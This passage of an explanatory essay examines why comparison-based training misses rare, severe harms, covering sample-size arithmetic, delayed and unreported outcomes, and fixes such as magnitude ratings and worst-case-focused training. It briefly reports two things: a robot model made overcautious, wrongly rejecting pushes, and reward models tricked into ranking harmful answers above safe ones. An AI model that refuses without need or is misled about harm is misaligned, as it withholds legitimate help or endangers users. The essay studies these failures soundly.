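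A simpler invented case shows why. Suppose an illness lasts either one day or nine days, with equal probability. "Three days" is closer to the truth than "nine days" when the illness lasts one day, and closer than "one day" when it lasts nine. Each answer therefore wins half its comparisons with each of the others, and the Bradley-Terry model gives all three a probability of one third, even though the illness never lasts three days.

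In the robot experiment, the error made the model too cautious. With the same safety threshold as before, it wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. Much of this increase came from physically impossible accidents, and it nearly vanished when Shi and colleagues removed these from the list of outcomes, although about 29 percentage points of probability were still misplaced. They didn't test whether comparisons could also make a model underestimate danger. Training on the outcomes themselves caused almost none of this distortion, which is a good reason to give a model counts of what happened instead of turning them into comparisons.

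### How many cases it takes

Once a developer records outcomes properly, there have to be enough of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing a harm with probability p at least once, the developer needs ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) cases:

| How often the harm occurs | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Seeing a harm once doesn't show which of two answers causes it more often. Suppose one answer leads to harm in 1 case in 1,000 and another in 1 in 2,000. A developer would need about 47,000 users for each answer to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard.

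Large companies have that many users. Meta's test of the heart emoji covered at least a million prompts for each version of the model, and Anthropic's paper *Who's in Charge?* drew on 1.5 million conversations. But a transcript usually doesn't show how the advice turned out. Users also ask about headaches in thousands of different ways and get different answers, so the developer has to decide which cases are similar enough to count together.

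### Late, unclear and missing outcomes

Composer's users usually respond within an hour. Jackson and colleagues want their training data to come from the current version or one very close to it, because older data makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. Feedback about a harm that took a month to appear would be too old, since Cursor could have released 144 newer versions by then.

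Medical outcomes are better recorded, but they also arrive late. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) takes its reward from the recorded hospital outcomes of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The paper describes this signal as sparse and late, and its method has to divide it among the earlier treatment decisions.

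Even when an outcome is known, its cause may not be obvious. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, put AI models in charge of buying for a simulated food wholesaler for 90 days. If the buyer delivered too little to a restaurant, the restaurant ordered less in the following weeks. If the shelves were empty, the sales records didn't include the shoppers who had left with nothing. Nine leading models played 323 rounds in which customers reacted this way. The model wrote down that its own short deliveries had caused the falling orders in only 69 of these rounds (21.4%), and in 12 it protected all its restaurant and catering customers within three days of realizing this.

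Claude Opus 5.5 once attributed the falling orders to weak demand and didn't protect its customers from short deliveries until five weeks later. In another round, Gemini 4 Argon happened to protect two customers and leave four exposed, which created something like an experiment. Only the four exposed customers cut their orders, and from this the model identified short deliveries as the cause. Chatbot developers rarely get such a clean comparison unless they assign answers to users at random.

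Experience can still teach a model something under these conditions. Bansal and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, partly by letting it continue from situations in other models' recorded games. In a business it had never seen, the share of rounds that lost more than $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%, though the gain in average profit could have been due to chance. These large losses were common before the training, and the simulator recorded every dollar.

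Real users who come to serious harm may never report it, because they have died, are too ill, or don't connect the harm with the advice. These missing reports can undo the benefit of recording how bad outcomes are. Take the risky advice again, and suppose half the users who did well report back, but only a tenth of those who were harmed do. Harm then makes up 0.2% of the reports instead of 1%, and the advice appears to be 0.59 units better than the safe advice. Collecting more reports in the same way would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

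### Letting harm happen

Telling a 1 in 1,000 risk of serious harm from a 1 in 2,000 risk would take a trial with 47,000 users for each answer, and about 70 people in total would be seriously harmed. If both answers were already in use and there was no reason to think either was worse, the trial might add no harm and could prevent a lot of it later. But if the developer already suspects that one answer is dangerous, giving it to 47,000 people to get better labels is very hard to defend. A trial is also unnecessary when the medical facts are already known, such as that a sudden severe headache can be an emergency.

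Protecting participants also removes data on outcomes. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, a filter blocked harmful replies. The blocked replies help estimate how often a model produces dangerous advice, but they can't show what people would have done with it. Learning from past hospital records exposes no one to new harm, but doctors give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, so a good treatment can look deadly.

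### Repairs for rare events

The most direct way to record the size of a harm is to collect numbers instead of only asking which answer is better. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) gathered more than 25,000 judgments of how much raters would pay to replace one answer with another. Raters reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer than choosing between answers. In a small test with two models that differed on three prompts, training on the amounts favored the rater's overall preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices alone.

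These raters still had to predict consequences from text, but a developer could ask the same question after the outcome is known. The developer would then need to change the method for making raters comparable. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each person's amounts by how widely those amounts vary. If a rater saw 99 results of +1 and one of −200, the spread would be about 20, so dividing by it would shrink the disaster to −10. For a rater who saw no disaster, ordinary results would stay close to full size.

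**Oversampling severe cases.** A developer can also include disasters in the training data more often than they occur in life. Meta did this with a rare good event, raising messages with hearts from 0.1% of the traffic to 10% of the data. The developer then has to correct for the oversampling. If disasters made up half the cases of risky advice, the average outcome of that advice in the data would be −99.5, and the model would become far too cautious. Giving each disaster a weight of 0.02 and each ordinary result a weight of 1.98 brings the average back to −1.01. If the data recorded only wins and losses instead of amounts, the same correction would restore the 99% majority for the risky advice.

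*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) proposes a related method that samples answers with low reward-model scores more often during training, so that the model gets more practice at avoiding them. This method would miss a reassuring answer that has a high score.

Training can aim to improve the average of the worst few percent of outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk, instead of the overall average. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version for RLHF that uses the worst-scoring share of a model's answers. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the whole distribution of harm scores with that of the model before this training, so that a good average can't hide a few very harmful answers. Their models gave less harmful answers than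 models trained to limit only the average harm, and were about as helpful.

In both methods, the "worst outcomes" are the answers with the worst scores, not the worst things that could follow from one answer. Chittepu and colleagues learn their harm scores from people's judgments of which answer is more harmful. If raters never think of the haemorrhage, the reassuring answer gets a low harm score and is not counted among the worst outcomes.

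Siththaranjan and colleagues come closer by having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, then using a score near the bottom. Their standard reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick it, compared with 13% for the cautious version. But they set the cutoff at the lowest 1%, which is too high to catch a harm that affects 1 user in 1,000.

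If the scores did reflect real outcomes, this kind of training could make a model too cautious. Suppose the risky advice lost 50 units in 1% of cases instead of 200. It would be 0.49 units better than the safe advice on average, but the worst 5% of its results would average −9.2, and a model trained on that worst-case average would reject it. A developer may want that much caution when advice could lead to deaths, but probably not when it could only waste time.

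Incident reports from users, doctors or journalists can reveal harms that no rater imagined. They don't show how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many victims stayed silent. Suppose 20 reports come in for every million people who got the reassuring headache answer. That rate is 1 in 50,000, below the earlier threshold of 1 in 10,000, so the reassuring answer would be the better one. But if only one victim in ten reports the harm, the true rate is 1 in 5,000, and the warning signs are worth including.

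Reports of failures are useful, even if they don't show how often the failures happen, when developers turn them into tests. Most of the security flaws that Wu and colleagues used came from public records of real vulnerabilities, and each became an attack that anyone can repeat on new code. A hospital's report of a missed haemorrhage could similarly become a test question that checks whether the next version of a model mentions the warning signs.

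If hospitals or insurers have already counted how often a harm occurs, a developer can give raters that base rate. This costs much less than following up thousands of users, and the harm can't go unnoticed. Raters may still exaggerate a stated risk of 1 in 1,000. To avoid this, the developer can ask them to judge only how bad the harm would be, then apply the rate itself. Published rates describe patients in general, and people who ask a chatbot about a headache instead of calling a doctor may be at higher or lower risk.
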